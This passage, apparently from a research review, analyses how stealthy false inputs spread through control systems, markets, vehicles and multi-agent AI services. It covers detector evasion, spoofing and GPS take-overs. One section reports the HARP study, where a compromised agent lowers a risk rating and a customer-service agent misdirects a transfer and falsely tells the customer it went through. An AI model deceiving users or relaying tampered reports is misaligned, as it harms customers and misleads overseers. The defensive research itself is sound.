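More recent work limits the energy of the attacker's input as well as the alarm signal. *Security Metrics for Uncertain Interconnected Systems under Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (2025) calculates the worst damage under both limits, and *Bilateral Cognitive Security Games in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Injection Attacks* (2025) applies the same idea to networks in which an attacker and a defender choose which points to attack and monitor. Even with the detector that responds only to changes, an attacker limited to 25 units of input energy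 could cause at most 4 × 25 = 100 units of damage energy in the tank, because its ordinary gain is 4. Such a limit makes sense if the attacker must act through a pump of limited size, but it is harder to justify when the attacker only types in a number, since a large false number takes no more effort to enter than a small one.

These calculations usually assume an attacker who knows the process, the controller, the detector and its threshold. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) defend this assumption in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* as a useful worst case, though real attackers may know much less. Their review also covers measures of the resources an attack needs, such as the smallest number of sensors or actuators (devices such as valves and motors) that the attacker must control. Attacks that need fewer of these are more likely. An attacker with full knowledge who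 controls both the sensors and the actuators can be provably undetectable. In the arrangement that *Stable but Unsafe* examines, the alarm signal cannot reveal tampered controller settings.

### How fast undetected damage grows

The output-to-output gain adds up damage over all time, but an operator also needs to know how quickly the damage accumulates. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) measured that rate in a room-sized water treatment plant built for experiments.

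They first tried crude attacks. In one part of the plant, a pump adds acid when the water's pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. A false high reading kept the pump running, and the detector caught it. It also caught the other attacks they tried, which suggested a perfect detection rate. But an attacker who knows the detector's threshold can always stay just below it. Against this attacker, every detector has a detection rate of zero by definition, so the rate can't be used to compare detectors.

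Urbina and colleagues measure a trade-off between two quantities. One is the greatest deviation per unit of time that an attacker can cause without detection. The other is the average time between false alarms, which shows how many false alarms operators must accept to keep the deviation that low. They prefer this time to the more familiar false-alarm rate because the meaning of a rate depends on how often the detector decides. A rate of 0.1% means a false alarm about every 17 minutes if the detector decides every second, but about every six weeks if it decides every hour.

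The measure distinguishes two common types of detector. A detector without memory compares each discrepancy with a threshold, so at every step an attacker can hide an error almost as large as the threshold. A detector with memory adds each discrepancy to a running total, subtracts a small fixed allowance, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit. Once the attacker has raised the total to the limit, each further error can be no larger than the allowance.

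The difference mattered in another part of the plant, where false readings made a tank's level appear to rise more slowly than it did. The controller closed the inlet when the reported level reached 0.8 m, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 m, so a hidden error of 0.3 m was enough for a spill. To prevent this, the detector without memory needed a threshold so low that it caused many false alarms, while the detector with memory could do it with about one false alarm every 170 minutes. That interval is a rough estimate because the plant ran for only eight hours without attacks, long enough for about three such alarms.

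A better model of the process also slowed the attacker. With the most detailed model of the water's chemistry, an undetected attack took more than five minutes to push the pH below 5, where the acid damages the plant's membranes. With a simpler linear model, it took less than three minutes. No model could prevent the damage indefinitely, but the delay is useful if someone intervenes in that time.

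The deviation per minute therefore has to be compared with the time to correction. If a detector lets an attacker add 1 cm a minute unnoticed, a 30 cm safety margin lasts half an hour, so an hourly inspection may come too late. *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (2021) gives a method for continuously estimating the shortest time in which an undetected attack could bring the system into an unsafe state. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) combines that time with how much of the unsafe region an attack could reach, and uses the result to issue a mild or an urgent warning. Both methods can warn operators before anyone has found an attack.

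### Spread between AI agents

AI agents that pass text to one another have no known equations like those for a water tank, so researchers have to run the agents and compare the results. In *HARP*, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated finance service in which seven agents handled tasks such as assessing risk, detecting fraud and serving customers. A router passed each request to the relevant agents, and a final gate approved or rejected transfers based on their reports. The researchers call the gate deterministic because it has fixed grounds for rejection, although a language model, gpt-4o-mini, applies them.

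One of these grounds is a medium or higher risk rating. In one recorded run, the database listed a customer as medium risk, but the risk agent reported low risk, and the gate approved a transfer of $3,875. The customer-service agent then sent the money to the wrong account and told the customer it had gone to the right one.

The experimenters ran each request twice from the same database, once normally and once with an attack. They scored how far each agent's output differed between the two runs, averaging a score from fixed rules with scores from two AI judges. The rules looked for changes in numbers, wording, account names and decisions, and for requests blocked in only one of the runs. The amplification is then

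total deviation of all agents / total deviation of the attacked agents

There were 12 scenarios, three for each of four types of attack. The table shows the average results without any defence. The impact score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects errors such as wrong accounts, wrong decisions and untruthful answers.

| Type of attack | Amplification | Attack success | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compromised agent | 3.91 | 58% | 0.18 |
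| Several agents working together | 1.47 | 69% | 0.30 |
| Misleading shared information | 1.64 | 71% | 0.33 |
| Delayed or persistent attack | 1.49 | 60% | 0.49 |

The attacks with the highest amplification had the lowest impact, partly because the ratio falls as the attacker controls more agents. If six agents take part in a transfer and all deviate equally, the ratio is 6 when the attacker controls one of them and 2 when the attacker controls three, even though the outcome is the same. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to which type of attack is more dangerous. The figures for delayed attacks are also less certain, since the percentages imply only 16 or 17 attack runs in each scenario.

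The most successful attack on a single agent lowered a risk rating and worked 88% of the time. Rahman and colleagues explain that the other agents treat the rating as evidence for their own decisions. The gate also has a cut-off for risk ratings, so a small change in the rating can change the gate's decision if it crosses the cut-off.

They also tested their own defence, IntegrityGuard, in which a language model compares each agent's output with its task and its tool-use records. If they conflict, it replaces the output with a blocking message. With one compromised agent, IntegrityGuard lowered the average amplification from 3.91 to 2.89 and attack success from 58% to 25%. The attack that lowered a risk rating still succeeded half the time. With IntegrityGuard in place, the service handled only 67% of legitimate requests correctly, down from 100%.

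The fall in amplification is weaker evidence for the defence than it looks. The total for all agents includes the attacked agents, so the ratio can be rewritten as

amplification = 1 + (deviation of the other agents / deviation of the attacked agents)

The amplification ratio cannot fall below 1, even if the attack does not spread, so one published result, 0.993, must contain a rounding or scoring error. The ratio can also fall because its denominator, the attacked agent's deviation, grows. In the first scenario, a compromised financial analyst reported false stock prices. With IntegrityGuard, the ratio fell from 3.4 to 1.5 because the attacked agent's deviation rose from 0.16 to 0.36, while the total deviation stayed at 0.55.

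This is probably because a blocking message differs from the agent's normal answer, so the scoring counts a successful block as deviation. IntegrityGuard helped in this scenario, cutting attack success from 44% to 6%, but neither the ratio nor the unchanged total shows why. Another defence, modelled on LlamaFirewall, reduced attack success to 30% in the same scenario, but amplification rose to 4.4. Ranking defences by this ratio alone would wrongly suggest that the second defence had made matters worse.

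The experiment still shows that a change to one agent can alter what several others do, which a count of successful attacks would not show. The size of the effect in real services is uncertain because the money, tools and customers were simulated, the attackers did not adapt to the defences, and the agents ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Newer models might notice more contradictions, or might rely on each other's reports just as readily.

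### Choosing a measure

A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The invented tank, for example, has a modest ordinary gain of 4, but its output-to-output gain is infinite if the detector registers only changes.

| Question | Suitable measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm does an attacker get for their effort? | Harm divided by the attacker's cost | The cost is often unknown |
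| How much can the system enlarge a disturbance? | System gain | Ignores alarms and needs a model |
| How much damage can an attack do without setting off the alarm? | Output-to-output gain | Needs an accurate model and ignores speed |
| How fast can undetected damage grow? | Deviation per unit of time, set against the time between false alarms | Needs simulated or real attacks |
| How far does a fault spread between AI agents? | HARP's ratio, with both totals shown | Can fall without any reduction in harm |

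Any ratio of damage to cost should appear beside the absolute harm. A forged message that costs $1 and causes $1,000 of damage has a ratio of 1,000, while an attack that costs $1 million and causes $100 million of damage has a ratio of 100. The forged message does more damage per dollar, but the larger attack does far more harm in total unless someone can repeat the forgery 100,000 times.

For past incidents, investigators can often estimate only the harm and the attacker's effort. They rarely have a reliable model of the whole system, and they cannot rerun a market crash without the false signal.

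## What have false signals done to automated markets?

In 2013 a false news report briefly lowered American share prices by almost 1%. In 2010 prices fell by more than 5% within minutes, without any news to explain the drop. Exchanges record orders and trades to the millisecond, so investigators can reconstruct a market crash in unusual detail. They know much less about why each trading program acted, because trading firms keep their software secret.

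### The false tweet of 23 April 2013

On 23 April 2013, attackers took over a Twitter account with nearly 2 million followers that belonged to the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency. The takeover followed phishing attempts on the agency's network (messages that trick people into revealing passwords). The Syrian Electronic Army, which supported the Syrian government, claimed responsibility. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was up more than 150 points that day.

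The attackers posted "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured" at 1:07:50 p.m. New York time, according to Fortune. The first high-speed trading firms reacted about 15 seconds later. By 1:10 the Dow had dropped almost 1%, from 14,698.25 to 14,555.96, according to *Tweeting Triggers Turmoil* (2013). The S&P 500, a broader index, lost about 0.9% and touched 1,563.03. Oil prices and American government bond yields also fell as traders moved money into safer investments.

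The agency announced at 1:12 that the tweet was false (Associated Press, 2013), and the White House spokesman told journalists that the president was fine. The Dow had regained all its losses by 1:17, a little over nine minutes after the tweet.

The most common estimate of the loss is $136.5 billion. According to International Business Times, Reuters calculated it by applying the S&P 500's fall of 0.93% to the index's value of about $14.6 trillion. *The Tweet That Rocked Wall Street* (2013) cites a USA Today figure of nearly $200 billion for the wider market. Both figures count the paper loss on every share at its lowest price, including the great majority that nobody sold.

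### Did people or programs start the selling?

Trading programs could read news in 2013. Fortune describes services from Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters that tagged the words in news articles and scored them as good or bad for a company or the market. Since 2009 another supplier, StreamBase, had let its clients feed tweets into their trading programs. A message containing "explosions", "White House" and "injured" would presumably have scored very badly.

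The media scholars Tero Karppi and Kate Crawford studied the crash, and *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (Gambini, 2015) describes their findings. Many of the financial analysts whose views they examined thought high-speed trading programs were involved. But the programs are proprietary, and Karppi says outsiders can rarely know exactly what a particular one does.

Eric Hunsader, who ran the market-research firm Nanex, told Fortune that people probably made the first trades. Most trading programs respond to data within milliseconds, so a 15-second delay suggests that a person read the message and decided to sell. It does not settle the question, because a program that waited to see how widely a message spread might also have needed several seconds. This message gathered 4,000 retweets in under five minutes.

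Programs probably did much of the later selling. Hunsader believed that some had detected the bad news and were set to exit the market quickly once prices moved. By his count, 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds. The price drop from the first sales could also trigger selling by programs that had never processed the tweet, which could lower prices further.

A careful reader had reason to doubt the report. The Conversation's *Why the AP hack is likely to happen again* points out that the capital letter in "Explosions" and the use of the president's first name departed from AP style. No other news organisation had confirmed the report, which was a much stronger reason to wait. But a trader who waits for confirmation will sell too late if the news is true, so competition rewards people and programs for acting without deliberation.

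### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the day of the 2010 crash, investors were already worried about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5%. The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 and at the time represented about $50,000 of shares. Since the morning, the value of waiting offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

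The official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, is a joint report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its summary and names Waddell & Reed as the fund company at the centre of the events. At 2:32 the company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall.

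The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It completed the whole sale in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

The program sold faster as volume rose, but volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-speed traders bought many of the first contracts, but they usually hold only a few thousand at a time, so they soon began selling too. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The volume figures were accurate, but they counted the same contracts each time they changed hands.

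A simplified calculation shows how this could feed on itself. Suppose that each contract the program sells leads to *k* further trades between fast traders within a minute. Each sale then adds 1 + *k* contracts to the volume, and the program sells 9% of that amount in the next minute, so the loop gain is

*g* = 0.09 × (1 + *k*)

If fast traders pass each contract on four times, the gain is 0.45 and the extra selling soon dies away. If they pass it on ten times, the gain is 0.99, and at eleven it exceeds 1. The real market also had other buyers and sellers, and nobody has published a measured value of *k* for that afternoon. But the program had no rule to stop selling if the volume came from its own sales.

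E-mini prices fell by about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41, then by another 1.7% in 15 seconds. By then, outstanding buy orders were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. CME Group, which runs the exchange, found that the sale of just 1,100 contracts, also worth roughly $58 million, accompanied a drop of 12.75 index points, or more than 1%, in about half a second. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software halted trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after.

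A separate crisis then followed in individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programs that paused automatically after a large price move so that staff could check what was happening. Staff considered whether the prices were errors, whether exchanges might later cancel trades, and whether there had been some catastrophe they had not heard about. Some firms resumed trading, but a significant number withdrew completely.

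Meanwhile, sell orders kept arriving, many from ordinary investors who had left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if a share falls to a certain price. With almost no genuine buyers left, some of these orders met "stub quotes", placeholder offers that firms had posted at absurd prices because they were obliged to quote at all times. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, for example, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*).

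### Did the fast traders behave differently?

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it in *The Flash Crash*. From more than 15,000 accounts, they identified those that bought and sold throughout the day without building up large holdings, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. They then tested whether the relationship between traders' holdings and second-by-second price changes was different during the crash, and found a difference for the slower market makers but none for the high-frequency traders.

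This result makes it harder to blame the crash on fast trading programs that suddenly malfunctioned or left the market. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so a sale of 75,000 was far more than they would normally hold. The result also suggests that the programs reacted mechanically, trading in the same pattern when conditions were no longer normal. This evidence is indirect, because trading records show an account's trades but not the rule or person behind them.

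High-frequency traders could still make the fall worse without changing their behaviour, because a rule that reduces a trader's risk on a normal day adds to the selling in a crash. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they had accumulated, while the fund company's program was also selling.

### How much did Navinder Sarao contribute?

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of helping to cause it. They alleged that he had placed large orders to sell E-minis that he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them. Such orders are spoofing in the sense used here, because they give other traders a false picture of how much is for sale.

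The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) explains how false orders can move prices. Traders can see the totals of waiting orders to buy and sell, and many use automated systems that look for an imbalance between them. If sell orders greatly outnumber buy orders, a program may predict that the price will fall and sell, which can cause the fall even if the original sell orders were never genuine.

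Sarao admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his false orders that day were worth $170 million to more than $200 million, or 20–29% of all visible sell orders. The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. He also pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, taking into account his autism diagnosis, his help with other cases and the four months he had already spent in a London jail.

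The settlement establishes that he contributed to an extreme imbalance of orders, but not that the crash depended on him. Aldrich and colleagues tested that claim using the full millisecond-by-millisecond record of E-mini orders. They confirmed that sell orders far from the current price had built up in the hour before the crash, which fits the accusation. But across a variety of sample days, they found little or no relationship between such orders and later price movements. They concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the fund company's sale in a nervous market was enough to explain it.

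Two facts from the case against Sarao support their doubts. He cancelled the orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest fall began. The court also found that the E-mini fell by an average of slightly more than one "tick" while his main program was running. A tick is the smallest possible price change, about 0.025%, so a 5% fall is about 200 ticks. His orders on 6 May were larger than his average, but less than twice as large.

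An average from calmer days may not apply to a market close to collapse, where the same small disturbance could have a much greater effect. Aldrich and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out programs that searched for distant imbalances and drove other traders away, and that any of millions of actions might have set off the fall in such a fragile market. The large sale is the better-supported explanation, and Sarao's spoofing may have left fewer buyers to absorb it. When he was sentenced, ten years after the crash, BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reported that the size of his contribution was still much debated.

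### Lending programs that trust one price

A trading program that reacts to false orders loses money on particular trades, but a lending program that accepts a false price can lose everything it holds. This can happen in decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) lend money without a bank. A borrower hands over digital tokens as security, and the program calculates how much to lend from the tokens' price, which it gets from a data feed called a price oracle.

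A hypothetical program lends up to half the value of a borrower's collateral, which it prices from a single, thinly traded market. A borrower puts up a million tokens worth $1 each, so the program should lend at most $500,000. If the borrower can push the quoted price to $10 for three minutes, the program values the tokens at $10 million and lends $5 million. The price then returns to $1, the borrower never repays, and the lenders lose $4 million because the tokens they hold against the $5 million debt are worth only $1 million.

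The feed may be working correctly, since someone really did trade at $10. Because the transactions are real, this is closer to behavioural hacking than to spoofing. The program cannot determine whether such trades are also illegal manipulation.

An average over time makes the attack harder. If the program uses the mean price over 30 minutes, three minutes at $10 and 27 at $1 give

(3 × 10 + 27 × 1) / 30 = $1.90

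and a maximum loan of $950,000, which is less than the tokens are really worth. To obtain the original $5 million, the borrower would have to hold the price at $10 for the full half hour while other people sold into it. The drawback is that an average also responds slowly to a genuine crash, so the program would go on lending too much against tokens that had already lost their value. Taking the price from several independent markets avoids that delay, but helps only if the same person cannot move all of them.

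### Circuit breakers

Markets use several kinds of circuit breaker to interrupt automatic reactions. A market-wide halt stops trading in all shares when an index falls by a set percentage. A price band prevents trades in a single share at prices too far from its recent price. A pre-trade limit checks an order before it reaches the market and may reject it because of its size or price. A pre-trade limit on the fund company's program could have slowed or stopped the sale when prices began to drop.

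The five-second trading pause in 2010 is the best-known apparent success. The exchange's rule paused trading when an order would have traded outside a range of 6 index points. Traders could still submit, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction. The SEC report found that selling pressure eased in those seconds and that buyers returned. Five seconds is far too short for most people to investigate anything, but the pause may have worked by interrupting the rapid resale of contracts and letting buy orders accumulate.

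Aldrich and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the recovery. From about the time the crash began, trade reports for a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 reached the public data feed with growing delays, so the feed showed old prices as current. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to be labeled as delayed, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices, then returned once they could see that the reports were delayed. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the delays may have been only a symptom of heavy trading. Still, the pause and the labels took effect at almost the same time, so the recovery is weaker evidence that the pause worked than it first appears.

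The 2010 crash also shows how a pause can do harm if it covers only part of a market. When the exchange stopped trading in the E-mini, buying and selling stopped together. But when individual firms paused their own programs, each for a sensible reason, they removed many of the buyers while other people's stop-loss orders continued to trigger sales. This left some shares with no genuine buyer. After the regulators' preliminary report in May 2010, the SEC introduced circuit breakers for every share in the S&P 500.

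The effect of a halt also depends on what triggers it. The E-mini rule responded to sudden jumps, so the contract could lose more than 5% in smaller steps before the rule acted. A rule based on the total fall would catch a steady decline, but traders could see the price approaching the limit. Anyone who fears being unable to sell during a halt then has a reason to sell just before it, which raises the loop gain when prices are already falling. Buyers may also hold back until the halt is over. But a trader who expects a halt to restore order has less reason to panic. The events of 2010 can't show which effect is stronger, because the E-mini rule gave traders no fixed price level to anticipate.

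Trading halts triggered by price alone cannot separate false reports from true ones. The false report in 2013 made the Dow fall only about 1%, so a halt set to trigger at a fall of several per cent would not have stopped trading. A threshold low enough to stop trading that day would also have stopped it on many days when the news was true.

### Who loses money when prices recover?

Techdirt's *Fake Tweet And Algorithmically Twitchy Financial Markets Lead To Market Swing* defends leaving such markets alone. It argues that people will always try to profit by acting first and will sometimes lose money by acting on a false story, which may be reasonable. It finds no way to prevent these swings without damaging markets that otherwise work well. The quick recoveries in 2010 and 2013 seem to support this view. Someone who held their shares throughout lost nothing from the false tweet, despite the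 estimate of $136.5 billion.

People who sold at the bottom lost money. If, hypothetically, investors sold $1 billion of shares at prices averaging 0.5% below the level to which the market soon returned, they would lose about $5 million to the buyers. This is tiny compared with the headline figure, but the sellers would not get it back when prices recovered, and the loss would not show up in an index that had returned to its starting level.

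It is hard to establish who lost money in 2013. Hunsader thought that high-speed firms had profited at the expense of mutual funds and other slow traders, and called the damage "a lot of paper cuts". Mutual funds invest many ordinary people's savings, so if he was right, some of the losses fell on people who had never tried to act first. But Hunsader was a critic of high-speed trading and gave no total for the losses, and funds that happened to be buying at the time would have gained.

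The evidence for 2010 is better. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, many of them from ordinary customers' orders. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, which had authority over both sides of the trades, cancelled all of them that evening. The market did not correct these errors by itself, and in a war nobody has the authority over both sides to reverse such errors.

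The cancellations also applied only to trades whose prices had moved beyond a cut-off. If a stop-loss order sold 100 shares worth $40 each for $20 each, the price was only 50% away, so the trade stood and the seller lost $2,000. More than 98% of the roughly 2 billion shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their earlier price, so large uncancelled losses made up a small proportion of trading, but the remainder could still have been up to 40 million shares.

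The speed of recovery also depended on how easily people could discover the truth. In 2013 the AP could disown the message within five minutes, and reporters could ask the White House whether the president was hurt. A false report about a secret negotiation or a bank's hidden losses might take days to disprove. By then, investors who had borrowed to buy their shares might have had to sell them, and they would not get them back when the report was corrected.

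## When does a spoofed sensor steer a vehicle or an aircraft?

A false sensor reading passes through several stages before it moves a car. A camera, laser scanner or satellite receiver takes a measurement. Perception software identifies what is around the car, such as a stop sign 30 metres ahead, and localisation software works out where the car is. A tracker follows each object from one image to the next, a planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller works the brakes and steering.

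A sensor error can grow or shrink at each stage of processing. Perception software sorts images into categories, so a small change in the light can add or remove a whole object. A tracker damps brief errors by comparing successive images, but it can keep tracking a false object after the image has gone. Extra sensors damp an error if they can outweigh the false reading, but not if any single sensor can trigger the brakes. The effect of the error then depends on the plan. For example, a stop sign missed at 40 metres does no harm if the car recognises it at 20. The controller normally carries out the plan exactly, even if the plan is based on a false reading.

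### Projected stop signs and pedestrians

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) added a picture of a stop sign to an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds. The driver-assistance system of a passing Tesla Model X braked, stopping the car in the middle of the road. It also braked when they projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road. In the January 2020 version of the paper, they add that such "phantoms" could make a car steer into the oncoming lane.

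How long a phantom image must appear is uncertain. A news summary by Vumetric, *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), gives 0.42 seconds as the time that reliably affected the Tesla and an eighth of a second for the Mobileye 630. The researchers' own page is the better source on the billboard test, but a reliable effect may well take longer than a single success. The Mobileye device only issues notifications, so a phantom sign produced a false message to the driver and no braking, whereas the Tesla could control the car in response to similar images.

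Nassi and colleagues think the Tesla probably followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, acting on what the camera detected even though the radar and ultrasonic sensors detected nothing. This policy makes sense because it makes the car less likely to miss a real pedestrian. Suppose two independent sensors each miss a pedestrian 1% of the time. A car that brakes when either sensor detects something will miss one pedestrian in 10,000, while a car that brakes only when both do will miss about one in 50. But an attacker can make the first car brake by spoofing just one sensor.

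Nassi and colleagues argue that phantoms are not software bugs, because the detector recognises the shape of a person or a sign, as it was trained to do. Nobody had trained it to tell a real object from a picture of one. To add that step, they use four small neural networks that examine the light, context, surface and depth of a detected object. Together, the networks identified 99.4% of the phantoms in tests without rejecting any real object. This is a plausibility check, although it uses the same camera as the detector.

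The tests used Tesla's hardware versions 2.5 and 3, so they can't show how a current car would respond. Researchers still consider the method a threat. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) includes an attack in which a projector casts false lane lines onto a test track, at the point the vehicle should reach after five seconds. Because the camera records the false lines from the road itself, such a test covers the whole path from camera to steering.

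*PHANTOM* (2025) uses a different illusion, anamorphic art, a distorted picture that looks correct only from a certain viewpoint. It deceived camera-based perception in more than 90% of attempts, across different detectors, weather and lighting, but this figure does not measure how often a car would brake or swerve. In networks where cars share what they detect, the attack also raised a measure of the shared information's staleness by up to 89%, so one picture could affect cars that never drive past it.

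### Traffic cones on robotaxis

People can also stop a car with a real object. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis run by Cruise and Waymo. The taxis stopped and usually stayed there until someone removed the cone.

This was behavioural hacking, since the cone was real and nobody had tampered with the software. Stopping is normally the safest response to an unexpected object, and the protesters made that response inconvenient using one cone for each car.

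Although all the cars in a fleet may run the same software, the effect did not spread from one car to another. Each car needed its own cone and someone to place it, so the harm could grow only as fast as the number of protesters and cones. The effect was also easy to undo. An operator can change how its cars respond with a software update, so these events are evidence about the fleets of 2023 rather than those on the road now.

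### From a missed sign to a missed stop

An attack can make a detector fail most of the time and still not change what the car does. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested five published combinations of attack and detector. Each attack used a printed pattern on a stop sign to keep a detector from recognising it. The researchers filmed the printed signs on a real road to measure how often each detector failed at each distance, then fed those failure rates into a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controller.

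The attacks had success rates of 5% to 71% against the detectors. But in the simulator, the car ran no stop signs in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, because the tracker always registered the sign while the car could still brake in time. At 30 mph, the car has to start braking at least about 15 metres from the sign. At distances of 15 to 20 metres, one of the attacks left the sign recognisable in 90% of the images.

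The 71% success rate also overstates the attack's effect, because most of those successes were misses that would have happened without the attack. The rate is an average over nine distance ranges, out to 45 metres. By the same average, that detector missed an untouched sign 66% of the time, because it never recognised one from more than 20 metres away.

Time works against an attacker who wants to hide something. At 30 mph a car takes about 0.37 seconds to cover five metres, and a camera that takes 30 images a second records 11 images on the way. If an attack hides the sign in 60% of images, and each image is an independent trial, the chance of hiding it in all 11 is

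0.6¹¹ ≈ 0.4%

A pattern that works in one image will often work in the next, so real images are not independent and the true chance is higher. The calculation still shows why a failure rate for single images is weak evidence of how the car will behave.

Such attacks can still work. Wang and colleagues then designed one that accounted for the sign's apparent size at each distance and the car's braking distance, and it raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70 percentage points. The earlier attacks had concentrated on the detector, and much of the effort behind them went into distances where missing the sign made no difference. Both findings come from a simulator with one combination of tracker, planner and controller, so another car might be more or less robust.

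### Signs that cars remember

Tests on production cars support the sceptical result, with an important exception. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published sign-hiding attacks on four car models from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They estimate that these results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold there in 2023. They did not know how the commercial software worked, so they prepared their patterns on public sign-reading models and hoped they would also work on the cars.

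Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car, 28 had no effect and the other two worked every time. The overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. An attack chosen at random would probably fail, but someone who had tested a particular car in advance might have a method that always works on it.

Part of the explanation appears to be that the cars stored a sign's type and location as soon as they recognised it, and kept them until they had passed the sign, however long that took. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds of no longer detecting it. Storing signs in this way is a form of latching, and it has opposite effects on two kinds of attack.

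To hide a sign, an attacker must succeed every time the system could recognise it. To create a false sign, one success is enough. Suppose there are ten such moments, and that an attack works half the time at each of them, independently. The chances of success are then

hiding a sign: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

creating a sign: 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

Wang and colleagues proved that, with this kind of memory, hiding a sign is never easier than creating one, and the two success rates can differ by more than 93 percentage points. When they rescored older hiding attacks to account for memory, some success rates fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the detector's inner workings.

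Adding memory to prevent missed signs therefore also makes false signs persist longer. The effect depends on how the car uses the signs. Many systems only display the sign, so a driver who knows the road has no 25 mph limit can disregard it, but a car that automatically obeys the sign would slow down.

### How one sensor can take over several

Phantom signs work on a single camera. A self-driving car can better protect its estimate of its position, because it calculates this from several kinds of sensor. One of them, GPS, is easy to spoof, since civilian satellite signals carry no proof of origin and a stronger transmitter nearby can replace them. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) investigated whether the other sensors limit the effect of a false GPS position.

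They studied software from Baidu's Apollo project, which at the time ran self-driving taxis in China. It combined GPS with a laser scanner, whose measurements it matched to a detailed map, and with an inertial sensor that registers acceleration and turning. The software used a Kalman filter, a standard method of merging uncertain measurements. The filter predicts the car's position from the inertial sensor and then corrects the prediction whenever a new measurement arrives:

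new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

In this simplified version, *K* lies between 0 and 1. It is larger when the filter's estimate is uncertain and smaller when the sensor's measurement is uncertain. A separate test discards any measurement too far from the prediction, which prevents a single extreme reading from steering the car off course.

A small example with invented numbers shows what can happen. Let GPS provide a position once a second with *K* = 0.1, and the laser scanner five times a second with *K* = 0.3. The filter discards any reading more than 0.6 m from its estimate. An attacker who keeps the GPS position 0.6 m to one side of the estimate shifts the estimate by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 m each time. The five laser readings that follow reduce the error to 0.7⁵, or 17%, of its previous size. The loop gain is therefore 0.17, and the error never exceeds

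0.06 / (1 − 0.17) ≈ 0.07 m

The real software behaved similarly when Shen and colleagues gave it noise-free artificial data. Even the worst false GPS positions they could find moved the estimate by less than 8 cm.

Now suppose the laser readings match the map poorly and the filter's position estimate is less certain. Its *K* for the laser falls to 0.05, and its *K* for GPS rises to 0.3. Each false position now shifts the estimate by 0.18 m, and the laser readings leave 77% of the error in place. After the sixth false position, the error passes 0.6 m. The laser readings are still correct, but they are now so far from the estimate that the filter's outlier test, which is meant to protect the car, discards them and leaves the error uncorrected.

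Shen and colleagues found this effect, which they call a take-over, in data from a real four-minute drive in California. They searched for the most damaging false positions in successive ten-second periods. In 71% of the periods, the estimate moved by less than 50 cm. In 14% it moved by more than 2 m, and in all of those the error grew exponentially. (In the invented example, the error would grow by only a fixed amount each second. The real filter also estimates speed and direction, so a false position probably gives it a false sideways speed too.) Take-overs tended to occur when the filter and the laser's map-matching were both relatively uncertain.

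An error of about 0.9 m in a car's estimated position is enough to put the car off the edge of a local road, and 2.4 m puts it in the oncoming lane. The controller continually steers the car towards the centre of its lane, so if the estimate drifts 1 m to the right, a correctly working controller moves the real car 1 m to the left.

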